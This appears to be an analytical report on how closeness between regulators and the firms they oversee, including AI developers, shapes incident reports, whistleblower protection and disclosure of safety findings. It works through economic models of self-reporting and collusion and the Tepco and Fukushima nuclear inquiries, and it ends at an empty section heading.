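# How closeness between regulators and AI developers affects incident reports, whistleblowers and the disclosure of safety findings

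## What closeness means, and what it might change

A safety regulator is a public body with legal authority over a hazardous activity. It sets rules, inspects the firms that carry out the activity, and can punish those that break the rules. These firms, called operators, include those that run power stations, airlines or laboratories that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators learn much of what they know from operators and their workers, and over the years the two sides come to know each other well. Scholars disagree about the effect of this familiarity, which may bring the regulator information that a stranger would not get, or may help the operator conceal problems.

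Suppose an engineer writes to the authorities about a danger at her plant, and they respond by calling her employer. The call may be the quickest way to find out whether she is right, but it also warns the people she has accused.

On 3 July 2000 an employee of General Electric International, which inspected reactors for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), wrote under his own name to Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. He said Tepco had falsified reports about cracks in a reactor at Fukushima. According to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), which relies on unnamed sources, the agency told Tepco the next day to look into it, and Tepco replied within hours that it could not confirm the problem. The agency's inspection in September found nothing. In December it sent Tepco the informant's documents, with his signature on them. The government maintained that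 the agency had given priority to protecting his identity.

The sequence of letters does not show why the agency went to the company. The agency belonged to the economics ministry and ran policy on nuclear fuel recycling, so it had reasons to spare the industry a scandal. But it may have had no other way to check a claim about old inspection files than to ask the company that held them.

### Forms of closeness

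Closeness here means any tie that makes a regulator depend on the operators it oversees, identify with them, or share staff, money, aims or information with them. These ties work in different ways.

Some forms of closeness come from the regulator's own legal basis. A dual mandate requires one body both to promote an industry and to police its safety. The Japanese agency came close to having one, because bad news about a reactor could damage the recycling policy it was also responsible for. Funding can have a similar effect. Where operators' fees pay the regulator's salaries, the regulator has less money for staff when the industry shrinks.

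Regulators and firms are also connected through the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes a US telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and soon afterwards left to become a vice-president at a regulated company. The same movement can also bring the regulator engineers who know where an operator records its problems. Delegation is a closer tie, because the regulator has the operator's own employees carry out official checks while the firm pays their salaries. On-site inspectors remain public employees, but after some years of daily contact they may come to see a problem as the plant manager does.

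Dependence on the operator's information is harder to remove than any of these, since the operator runs the machine. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports an example from November 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for the EU's AI rules, said that AI developers must report serious incidents to her staff and had done so, but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their AI agents were doing.

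### Why closeness is not capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator regularly serves the interest of the industry it regulates instead of the public's. The idea comes mainly from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the rules then work mainly for its benefit. Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. The industries he described wanted subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products and fixed prices. He observed, for example, that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938. His argument is about who gains from a closed market, and it would need further work before it could explain who learns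 of a safety problem such as a cracked reactor.

Carpenter and Moss brought the concept nearer to safety with what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get weaker rules or laxer enforcement than the law intended. They also made the charge harder to prove. Anyone who alleges capture should, on their test:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
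- show that the industry acted with that aim, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Carpenter and Moss argue that showing an industry had a motive for capture, or that it benefited from regulation, is not enough to prove capture. One of their examples of weak proof is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, because it would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. The letter shows only what one interested lawyer predicted, though scholars have cited it ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, while under strong capture it would be better off with no regulation or with a new regime.

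A regulator can be captured without being close to the firms it oversees, for example if it gives way because they threaten it with political or legal retaliation. Closeness doesn't always lead to capture either, and an inspector with a desk at the plant may still write down everything she sees. An agency may also do an informant great harm without meeting the strict test of capture. It might give his papers to the company he accused because it can think of no other way to check them, and the reason would make little difference to him.

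### Reports, whistleblowers and findings

An incident is an event that caused harm or could have. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls an incident that did no harm a near miss. It cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Most of the events a regulator might learn from therefore harm no one and don't make the news. A self-report is an operator's own report of an incident or violation to an authority. The law can make self-reports mandatory, which it usually does only for serious harm, or leave them voluntary. Reports can also be confidential, meaning the recipient knows the reporter's name but withholds it, or anonymous, meaning the recipient never learns it.

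A whistleblower is a person in an organisation who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone, inside or outside it, who can act on the report. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone for raising a concern. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that often only the people who helped build an AI model can recognise its risks. They also identify a gap in the law as of mid-2025. California's general whistleblower statute, then the most important protection for employees of leading AI companies, covered only reports of broken laws, so it left out serious dangers that no law yet forbade. Where the statute offers little protection, much depends on how the official who receives the report handles it.

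A safety finding is the result of a test, audit or investigation of how safe a system or plant is. The question here is whether the regulator publishes the finding, how soon, and how much of it.

Openness about findings can conflict with protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, a whistleblower told Japan's current nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, that Chubu Electric Power had selected data that understated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant. The authority normally publishes nearly all its exchanges with power companies. According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026), it began questioning the company in May and got an admission in December, but didn't tell the public until January 2026, partly to protect the source. To outsiders, those eleven months of silence would have looked the same as a regulator covering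 for an operator.

### The path of one report

Suppose an engineer finds that a safety test went worse than her company has told the regulator. She tells her manager, who decides whether this counts as an incident. A vague legal threshold gives him discretion. Wei and Heim write that when US rules left it unclear which defect documents car makers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety. If the manager has a friend at the regulator, he can call and ask whether to report the result. The call may alert the regulator weeks before a form would have, but the friend may also assure him that no form is necessary, leaving no written record.

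If the company files nothing, the engineer can go to the regulator herself. An official who used to work for the company may know immediately which log to request, but someone hoping for a job there next year may prefer not to ask. If the regulator can't test her claim on its own, it has to go back to the company, and its questions can reveal her name or a detail that identifies her. Her colleagues will notice what happens to her, and that will partly determine whether they ever report anything themselves.

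The regulator then has to decide whether to publish. If it has its own measurements and no stake in the industry, it can publish what it found. If it relied on data that the operator shared under an agreement, it may need the operator's consent, and a duty to promote the industry gives it a reason to delay. So close ties can help a report reach the regulator sooner but also keep it from being published.

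### Two expectations, and a body in between

The pessimistic view has a long history. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) cites a report on the US Food and Drug Administration by associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, which held that wherever the law leaves an agency discretion, "industry, not the consumer, benefits". The same argument can apply to safety information, even without bribes or an intentional cover-up. A regulator that approved a plant shares the embarrassment when the plant fails, and Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid soliciting reports that could hurt their own reputation. Close ties strengthen the interest both sides have in keeping failures quiet. Employees who see a complaint reach their boss stop complaining, and the resulting drop in reports looks like an improvement in safety.

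The optimistic view starts from the operator's ability to withhold information. A regulator can punish a failure to report only if it discovers the failure, and it usually won't discover unreported near misses. A hostile regulator therefore gets what the law requires, in wording chosen by the company's lawyers. Wei and Heim list legal uncertainty and fear of liability among the most common reasons for not reporting. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit reports if the law prevented those reports from being used in court. Wei and Heim credit the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with real gains in safety knowledge. The FAA built its voluntary programmes on close cooperation with the airlines, but they warn that a similar relationship with AI developers could raise concerns about capture.

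The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different steps. Operators might tell a friendly regulator more while the public learns less. A rise in reports would then support the optimists' view of what operators tell the regulator, but it wouldn't show whether the public learns more. Even that support would be uncertain, because reports also rise when more things go wrong.

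A third proposal is for an intermediary without enforcement powers to receive reports in place of the regulator and remove the names. In American aviation, NASA does this for the FAA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA does not regulate airlines, and the FAA may not, with certain exceptions, use the reports to punish anyone. This makes it harder to hold firms accountable. Wei and Heim find that few systems both help an industry learn and hold firms responsible, because punishment deters the reports from which others could learn. Removing names also gives the people who report little protection when only five people could have known the facts. An American railway scheme based on the aviation one has attracted few companies.

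### Who oversees AI developers

A nuclear regulator can refuse to let a reactor restart, but few of the bodies that oversee AI developers have a comparable licensing power. The closest to a conventional regulator is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, those that can do many kinds of task. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover. The Commission began in late August with formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes as a preliminary tool. The AI Office also runs a channel through which employees, contractors and shareholders of AI companies can report breaches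 confidentially or anonymously. It opened in November 2025, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), but Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that legal protection for its users was due only from August 2026.

The United States relies on a testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI described its role as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government and announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Since 2025, California has had a law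 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state government and sets up a hotline for the public. Private evaluators also test models, but the large developers can limit their access or do without them, the Associated Press reports.

Much of AI oversight requires some closeness to developers, because a tester who works by agreement may lose access to the model if they lose the developer's goodwill. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can still enter a plant after falling out with the power company that runs it.

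### Kinds of evidence

Economists have built formal models of when a firm reports and when a supervisor keeps silent, but the results depend on assumed incentives that real officials may not have. Public inquiries can compel testimony and reconstruct who told whom, but governments usually appoint them after disasters, so they rarely examine close relationships under which nothing went wrong. Reporting systems do record many harmless events, though the count rises both when people are more candid and when there is more danger. An experiment can vary who receives a report and hold everything else fixed, but its participants have no career to lose. Statistical studies observe real careers, but ties between regulators and firms are not assigned at random. Surveys record what employees say they did or would do. The conduct of AI developers is the most direct evidence, but it offers the fewest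 cases, and many of these are known mainly from the companies' own accounts.

Carpenter and Moss compare a typical charge of regulatory capture to the murder case against a son whom neighbours heard quarrelling with his father days before the father was killed. The quarrel is enough to justify investigating the son but not to convict him. Most single pieces of evidence about closeness are similarly limited. The evidence is stronger when an inquiry, a set of reporting figures and an experiment agree, because each is open to a different error.

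## Theory: when firms report and when supervisors stay silent

Economists have modelled how a firm decides whether to admit a fault, how an official decides whether to pass on what she knows, and how an employee decides whether to speak up. In these models, people weigh what they would gain against what they would lose and act on the result. The models describe engineers and inspectors crudely, but they make clear what has to be true for closeness between regulators and developers to help or harm reporting. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

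### A firm that can report itself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) starts from an economic account of law enforcement in which the authorities catch only some of those who cause harm. If the fine for a safety violation is 100 and inspectors discover one violation in ten, a firm that stays silent pays 10 on average. If the regulator then offers a reduced fine for self-reporting, a firm that cares only about its average costs will report when the reduced fine is below 10 and stay silent when it is above 10.

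Offering a reduced fine to firms that report their own violations need not weaken deterrence. If the reduced fine is 9.99 and the expected fine without reporting is 10, a violation costs the firm almost as much as before. Kaplow and Shavell found two advantages for society. The authorities save the expense of detecting the firms that report, and those firms face a certain small fine instead of a small chance of a large one. A risk-averse firm would even accept a reduced fine somewhat above 10.

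The scheme works only if firms that stay silent risk being caught and penalized. If a regulator stops inspecting because firms now seem frank, those firms have no financial reason to report, however small the penalty for reporting. This is a problem for the version of the optimistic view that relies on trust, because firms in this model report out of fear that an inspector will find the fault anyway.

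Near misses are harder for inspectors to discover because an event that harmed nobody leaves few traces outside the firm. If inspectors would discover only one in a hundred, the firm reports a near miss only when the penalty for a reported one is below 1 percent of the penalty for a concealed one. A regulator that wants to hear about near misses therefore has to set almost no penalty for those that firms report, and outsiders may find that leniency hard to tell from favouritism.

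A manager who files a report may lose his job even if the report saves the company money. Angelucci and Han, who build on this work in a model of corporate crime, observe that schemes for companies that report often protect the employees involved as well as reducing the company's sanctions. Schemes for employees who report are rare, and they have no systematic way of setting what the company should then pay. An engineer who signed a false test result may therefore have good reason to stay quiet even when her employer would gain from a confession.

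### An official whose silence has a price

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority fines the firm whenever it finds a violation. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper published in revised form in 1986, the economist Jean Tirole asked what happens when the person who finds a fault can profit from hiding it.

His simplest example is a factory where a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner cannot observe quality in time, so he can base pay only on delivery. He hires a production engineer to sample the parts and report how many are faulty, but the engineer can understate the number.

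If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, he can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage and pay the worker less when the sample is bad. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the owner knows as much as if he had checked the sample himself.

Tirole next lets the worker reward the engineer in secret. Each faulty part in the report costs the worker money, so he will pay for a clean report. The engineer earns the same wage whatever he writes, so even a small favour can buy his silence. Tying his wage to what he reports doesn't help. If the owner docks the engineer's pay for bad samples, the engineer has a reason of his own to hide them. If the owner instead pays him a bonus for each reported fault, and the bonus is larger than the worker's loss, the two of them make more money from bad parts than from good ones. In this extreme case the engineer is useless to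 the owner, who would do better not to hire him.

The result is less bleak when the owner later observes something related to quality, such as breakdowns. He can then make the engineer's pay depend on it, which gives the engineer a reason to press the worker. The nearest equivalent in safety regulation is an accident, but accidents are rare and may come years after the responsible official has left.

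Tirole meant the argument to apply well beyond factories, and his examples include voters, their government and a regulated firm. He expected most hidden rewards to be something other than money. A later job at the firm would be one such reward, though only career data can show whether officials respond to it. As evidence that such coalitions exist, he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers and superiors found it very hard to learn from the foremen what happened in the workshops.

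### Smaller stakes and stricter rules

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, replace the owner with Congress, the engineer with a regulatory agency and the worker with a regulated firm. The agency sometimes obtains evidence about the firm that Congress lacks. It can hide this evidence but cannot fabricate any. The firm profits when Congress is uninformed, so it is willing to spend up to the amount of that profit to keep the evidence hidden.

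Suppose a firm saves 100 if an official keeps a finding hidden. Favours have to be discreet, which makes them inefficient, so let each unit the firm spends be worth only 0.4 to the official. The firm can then offer her favours worth at most 40 to her. Congress will get the finding if it rewards her with more than 40 for disclosing it. A smaller reward will work if Congress also lowers what the finding costs the firm. If silence saves the firm only 50, a reward just above 20 is enough.

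Laffont and Tirole concluded that the way to guard against capture is to reduce the stakes that interest groups have in regulation. For a regulated firm, this means "low-powered" incentives, under which it keeps only a small share of any saving it makes. This advice creates a problem for safety, because a smaller fine gives the firm less reason to corrupt an official but also less reason to report. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, halving the fine from 100 to 50 also halves the highest reduced fine the firm would accept for reporting, from 10 to 5.

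In Laffont and Tirole's model, an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress uninformed, because an official can withhold a finding she has but can't supply one she lacks. They explicitly reject the view that regulation goes to whoever will pay most for it. By their reasoning, a firm that wants a bad test result hidden has more influence than neighbours who want it published, even if both would pay the same.

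Rules that leave no discretion are attractive for the same reason. If the law requires every pressure reading above a fixed limit to go straight to a public register, the inspector has no decision to sell. Tirole argued that organisations rely more on impersonal rules when there is a danger of coalitions, and that people in the middle of the hierarchy then use less discretion than their knowledge would allow. He argued that this danger also makes long relationships less desirable, because they help the parties enforce a secret bargain. This was his explanation for the use of outside consultants and of independent, mobile corps of civil servants.

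The drawback of such rules is that the register will omit readings just below the limit, even when an experienced inspector would have found them alarming. Not all models support such rules, either. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) shows that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent them from colluding with workers, provided that collusion reduces the organisation's total output and the parties bargain without full information.

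A publication rule also does little about an inspector who never takes the reading. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to include a supervisor who accepts a favour in return for not monitoring at all. They found that the principal can ignore this danger when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Tests of a complicated plant or a large AI model are often expensive, so this result may not apply to them. An inspector who never ran the test also leaves no suppressed document for a later inquiry to find.

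### Cooperation and a third party

Tirole's remedies keep officials and firms apart, and may therefore destroy useful cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, argued that the features of regulation that encourage cooperation often encourage capture and corruption too. The usual protections against capture are to limit discretion, have one agency oversee several industries and rotate staff, all of which make cooperation harder.

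The case of rotation can be worked through with a simple repeated game. Each year a firm can show its inspector its problems, and she can respond flexibly instead of going by the book. This arrangement is worth 3 a year to the firm. If it hides a problem from her while she trusts it, it gets 5 that year, but she finds out and goes by the book from then on, which is worth only 1 a year. Let q be the chance that the same inspector returns next year, and let any new inspector start afresh. Honesty pays if

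3 ≥ 5(1 − q) + q,

which means that q must be at least 0.5. If the agency moves its inspectors so often that the firm has less than an even chance of seeing the same one again, the firm does better to hide the problem. The trouble is that a corrupt bargain depends on the same condition. An inspector who overlooks a fault this year in return for a favour next year also needs to expect that the relationship will last.

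Ayres and Braithwaite proposed leaving the relationship in place and adding a third party, a public interest group such as a trade union or an environmental organisation. The group gets access to all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can bring a case itself if the regulator will not. A firm that wants silence then has to win over both the regulator and a group that exists to oppose it. They also concluded that some forms of capture are desirable, for instance when a firm makes an agency consider costs it had wrongly ignored.

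However, the group's access could lead firms to disclose less. A manager who would tell an inspector about a near miss in confidence may say nothing if a union that can prosecute is present. Full access would also include informants' names, and each additional reader could leak them. Tripartism therefore seems better suited to checking what a regulator does with a finding than to encouraging the first confidential report.

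### Why a regulator should sometimes act without a report

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) studied an employee's decision whether to report misconduct. In this report's terms, a regulator can inspect a firm, and an engineer knows whether the firm is misbehaving, but nobody can verify what she says. The firm can credibly threaten to retaliate against her if the regulator inspects.

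Suppose the regulator inspects whenever, and only when, it receives a report. An inspector's arrival then proves that someone reported. A manager can tell the engineer in advance that she will lose her job if an inspector comes. If she believes him, she stays silent and no inspector comes, so the threat works without the firm having to fire her.

If the regulator also inspects some firms about which it has heard nothing, a manager who made the same threat will sometimes have to dismiss an engineer who kept quiet or reveal that he was bluffing. This makes intimidation less attractive to the manager, and an engineer who did report can plausibly deny it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too closely to information shuts down the channel through which it comes. Japan's nuclear agency gave its informant no such deniability, because it contacted Tepco the day after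 he wrote to the agency.

An example shows how much this protects engineers who report. Suppose an engineer reports at 10 of every 100 plants, and the regulator inspects 80% of the plants with a report and 20% of the rest. It makes 26 inspections, 8 of which follow a report. When a manager sees an inspector arrive, there is a 31% chance that an engineer reported, whereas under the earlier policy the manager could be certain of it.

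The regulator in this example also ignores a fifth of the reports, because if it acted on every one, the manager would know after a year without an inspection that nobody had reported, and he could safely reward his staff for their silence. But few officials could defend ignoring a credible warning about a reactor. They could instead inspect after every report and raise the rate of other inspections to 30%. That would mean 37 inspections, 10 of them prompted by a report, so the manager's estimate of the chance that an inspection followed a report would fall to 27%. This would protect the informant better after an inspection, but it would require 11 more visits.

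Closeness can make it easier or harder to hide why an inspector is asking a question. An inspector who is at the plant every day and asks about everything can ask about one weld without arousing suspicion. But if she is on good terms with the manager, she may tell him why she is asking.

Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, tested the idea using random audits. She noted that audits might encourage whistleblowers both by giving them plausible deniability and by making it more likely that someone will listen. A rise in reports after the audits would therefore support the theory only if the test could separate these two effects.

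Heavier punishment can make employees' reports less useful. In a preliminary paper, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2020) modelled witnesses who risk retaliation from someone who may have committed several offences. They considered a court that adds up the accusations to judge whether he committed at least one offence, without specifying which. When conviction brings severe punishment, the court learns almost nothing from the witnesses' reports and offences are frequent. A larger fine makes firms readier to confess in Kaplow and Shavell's model, but it may do harm where the evidence is employees' word.

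### A worked reporting threshold

Kaplow and Shavell's comparison can be extended to show how these effects combine. The term for a whistleblower is an extension made here and forms no part of their model. Let F be the full fine, p the chance that an inspection finds the fault, and w the chance that a whistleblower reveals it. If the two chances are independent, the fault stays hidden with probability (1 − p)(1 − w), and the firm reports if

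reduced fine < F × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − w)].

With F = 100 and both chances equal to 0.10, the threshold is 100 × [1 − 0.9 × 0.9] = 19. The table shows how the threshold changes with the regulator's behaviour, and whether a firm would report if the reduced fine were 15.

| The regulator | p | w | Share of discovered faults it fines | Threshold | Firm reports at 15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps names secret | 0.10 | 0.10 | All | 19.0 | Yes |
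| Leaks names | 0.10 | 0.02 | All | 11.8 | No |
| Leaks names, has better access | 0.20 | 0.02 | All | 21.6 | Yes |
| Leaks names, has better access, is lenient | 0.20 | 0.02 | Half | 10.8 | No |
| Keeps names secret, has better access | 0.20 | 0.10 | All | 28.0 | Yes |

When a regulator leaks names, fewer employees speak, and the threshold falls from 19 to 11.8. If closeness also gives inspectors better access and doubles their chance of finding the fault, the threshold rises to 21.6, above the original 19. If the same regulator then imposes the fine only half the time, the threshold falls to 10.8. In theory, then, closeness can bring more reports or fewer, depending on how much access the regulator gains, how often it still enforces the rules and whether it protects its informants.

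In this example, inspectors would have to raise their chance of finding the fault from 10% to about 17% to make up for the leaks. A regulator with the better access could let off roughly one firm in eight and still receive as many reports as the regulator that kept names secret. Reporting is highest in the row that combines close access with secrecy about names, and the model allows that combination.

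The lenient regulator in the table forgives firms that hid a fault but still collects the reduced fine from those that reported one. If it also waived half of the reduced fines, a firm would expect to pay 7.5 for reporting and 10.8 for hiding the fault, so it would report. Leniency toward firms that stayed silent thus discourages reports, while leniency toward those that came forward encourages them. An observer can't tell from a low number of fines alone which firms a regulator is favouring.

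Publicity can also deter a firm from reporting. Suppose bad press costs the firm 5, whether the fault becomes public through its own report or through discovery. In the first row of the table, the highest reduced fine the firm will accept then falls from 19 to just under 15, so it keeps quiet if the reduced fine is 15. If the regulator promises to keep self-reports from the public, the limit rises to almost 20 and the firm reports, but the regulator can't tell anyone else what it learns from the report.

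### What the models leave out

In Tirole's model, the engineer knows that a part is faulty and decides whether to say so. But an inspector who has worked alongside a plant's engineers for ten years may sincerely share their belief that a certain crack is harmless. A reward for disclosure won't change what she reports, because she doesn't think she has anything to disclose. Better access would not help much either, because she would still have to recognise the fault when she saw it. Rotation might help because a newcomer has not yet learned to regard the crack as normal, though this effect is absent from Tirole's model.

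Loyalty only partly fits the models. Tirole can treat friendship between a foreman and his workers as another hidden reward, but then a large enough payment should persuade the foreman to betray them, and people don't always betray their friends for money. Some engineers will stay silent about a colleague's mistake even though nobody has threatened them. Others will report a danger and accept that it will end their careers, which makes w higher than self-interest alone would suggest.

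The models of self-reporting also assume that a firm already knows what it did, but a firm that expects to be penalized for every fault it finds may not look as hard.

The most serious omission for new technologies is hazards that break no law. If the fine is zero, the threshold is zero whatever p and w are, and the firm in the model has no reason to report even a grave danger. Legislators can address this by penalizing a firm for failing to report an incident, rather than for the hazard that caused it, as they do when they require AI developers to report serious incidents. The firm's managers must still judge which incidents are serious.

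## Inquiries into nuclear cases

Nuclear regulators deal with the same few operators for decades, and after a serious failure governments often appoint an investigator who can read the correspondence between the two. In each of the cases below, from Japan, the United States and South Korea, the record shows who knew about a danger, who reported it, what the regulator did next, what happened to the person who reported it, and when the public found out.

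### A letter about a steam dryer

Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American General Electric inspector living in the United States, wrote to the Japanese authorities in July 2000. According to the chronology in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002), he wrote that he had found six cracks in the steam dryer of reactor 1 during a 1989 inspection at Fukushima Daiichi. The cracks were bad enough to require a new dryer, he reported, but he had to sign a report that left them out.

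Sugaoka wrote to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, and the file passed to the new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency in January 2001. Japan had just enacted legal protection for people who report nuclear operators, and his letter was the first sent under it, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Officials followed up the letter but could confirm nothing. The magazine's sources said this was because Tepco had destroyed the inspection records and had apparently repaired the equipment on its own initiative.

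In August Sugaoka told the ministry that he did not want his identity disclosed. In a second letter, on 13 November, he reported a wrench left inside a reactor and said officials could now tell the people concerned who he was. The ministry therefore had some form of consent when it sent Tepco his signed papers on 25 December, but a review committee under the economics minister still called the handover extremely inappropriate. Tepco had not needed his name to investigate, and the papers also contained private information about him. According to Tepco's *Outline of Related Events*, the ministry also told the company that day to handle both complaints under the article of the nuclear law that dealt with such reports.

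The agency spent most of the next year exchanging letters with Tepco, the company Sugaoka had accused. In June 2001 it suggested that Tepco ask General Electric about the dryer, and General Electric replied to Tepco that the man in charge at the time had left. The agency did not decide to approach General Electric itself until October 2001, fifteen months after Sugaoka's first letter. By March 2002 General Electric had told the agency that other reports might be false too, and it later supplied copies of inspection documents that Tepco had thrown away. The agency and Tepco published 29 suspected cases on 29 August 2002, nearly 26 months after Sugaoka first wrote.

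The reactors kept running in the meantime. Onishi and Belson (2011) report in *Culture of Complicity Tied to Stricken Nuclear Plant* that the disclosure of Sugaoka's name effectively shut him out of the industry. Tepco's chairman and president resigned and then received advisory posts at the company. The ministry disciplined six people, including the head of the agency.

The Japan Atomic Energy Commission also summarised Tepco's explanation of why its staff had hidden the cracks. Maintenance workers cared most about finishing inspections on schedule and restarting the reactor. They came to feel that it was better not to report a fault to the state if it didn't threaten safety, and some then concluded that they did not have to. The main deterrent to reporting at Tepco was therefore lost time, which a regulator could not reduce by promising the lower fine in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

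In October 2002, Tepco admitted to worse misconduct. During leak tests for official state inspections in 1991 and 1992, workers had pumped compressed air into the containment of reactor 1, the shell that holds in radioactive material after an accident, to make the leak rate look lower. The government planned to close the reactor for a year. TokyoProgressive recounts that Tepco had to temporarily shut down all 17 of its reactors in 2003.

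In January 2007, Tepco admitted that it had falsified data nearly 200 times at three nuclear plants between 1977 and 2002 to pass compulsory inspections more easily, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*. The three-year limit for prosecution had expired in every case.

The review committee mostly described poor investigative methods rather than friendship between the agency and Tepco. It said officials should have met Sugaoka early on and used their legal power to demand a report from Tepco much sooner. However, it also doubted that they had ever intended to publish early. The agency had one good way to check the claim without Tepco, which was to ask the contractor that had done the inspection, but it left that to Tepco for more than a year. Lack of expertise can't explain this, since asking the contractor required no knowledge of steam dryers. Habitual deference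 to Tepco would explain it, but so would inexperience, as this was the first complaint under a new law.

The ministry's advisers then proposed making the operators' own inspections a legal duty, raising penalties for organised falsification, and releasing information about minor faults. A panel of outside experts would oversee the agency's investigations of complaints, but the agency stayed inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

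### Two official readings of Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactor cores melted. Of the four main inquiries that followed, the Japanese parliament's made the strongest charge. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) calls the accident "manmade" and describes the regulator's relationship with the operators as a typical example of regulatory capture.

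Much of the commission's evidence concerned how officials wrote the safety rules. The agency told operators that they did not need to prepare for a station blackout, the loss of all power at a plant, because it was unlikely, and then asked them to write the report explaining why this was acceptable. The agency ignored several requests for the documents, and the commission had to use its legal powers to get them. In 2006 the agency had ordered operators to check their plants against new earthquake standards by 2009. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of the findings, Tepco decided internally to put off its final reports until 2016. By the day of the earthquake, it had carried out none of the required reinforcement on reactors 1 to 3.

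Two of the commission's findings concern what the public was told. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, a second oversight body, began revising its emergency guidelines in 2006 to match international standards. It worried that residents who had heard for years that the plants were safe would be alarmed and would then oppose a plutonium fuel project. It never explained to them how the new measures would help. On 14 March 2011, Tepco did not tell the public that pressure was rising in reactor 3 because the agency had forbidden the announcement, although the prime minister's office had asked only to be told what the company was releasing.

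The blackout papers come close to showing the policy shift required by Carpenter and Moss's test of capture. The commission also described the industry's intent, reporting that the Federation of Electric Power Companies lobbied for years to avoid any finding that might stop a reactor or help a plaintiff. But it wrote that lack of expertise "resulted in" capture. An agency that lets the industry write its rules because its own staff lack the expertise has a different problem from one that does so as a favour, even if the rules are the same.

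The government's own inquiry, in the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), describes a regulatory agency that gave priority to domestic paperwork and had too few people to keep up with foreign regulators. It lists work pressure from earthquake checks as one reason officials put off a wider analysis of risks such as tsunamis. It recommends more staff, more specialised skills and an adequate budget. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of all four inquiries, found no discussion in the government's report of collusive ties between officials and utilities, although the committee did recommend separating the new regulator from the promotion of nuclear power. *Lessons From Fukushima* calls this omission odd. The Democratic Party government that appointed the committee had every reason to blame its Liberal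 Democratic predecessors for such ties, and the Liberal Democrats had demanded a separate parliamentary inquiry partly because they feared it would.

The two bodies also gathered evidence differently. The parliamentary commission could have documents seized and held most of its hearings in public. The government's committee had no power to compel anyone. It heard its 772 witnesses in private because its chairman, Yotaro Hatamura, believed that openness would make it harder to discover anything new. The blackout papers suggest that compulsion matters most when the regulator itself is under investigation.

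Other evidence supports both readings. Onishi and Belson found that four former top officials of the economics ministry had served in succession as vice-presidents of Tepco between 1959 and 2010, in what people called the ministry's "reserved seat". Officials also moved back and forth between the divisions that promoted nuclear power and those that regulated it. But Onishi and Belson also quote Satoshi Sato, an engineer with nearly 30 years in the industry, who said the agency had the legal authority to regulate but lacked the technical ability to judge what utilities proposed. It therefore relied on panels of current and retired industry engineers, which gave it a reason not to offend them. Critics interviewed in The New York Times' *Nuclear Disaster in Japan Was Avoidable, Critics Contend* (2012) blamed complicity among like-minded insiders rather than outright corruption.

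### What the inquiries of 2012 missed

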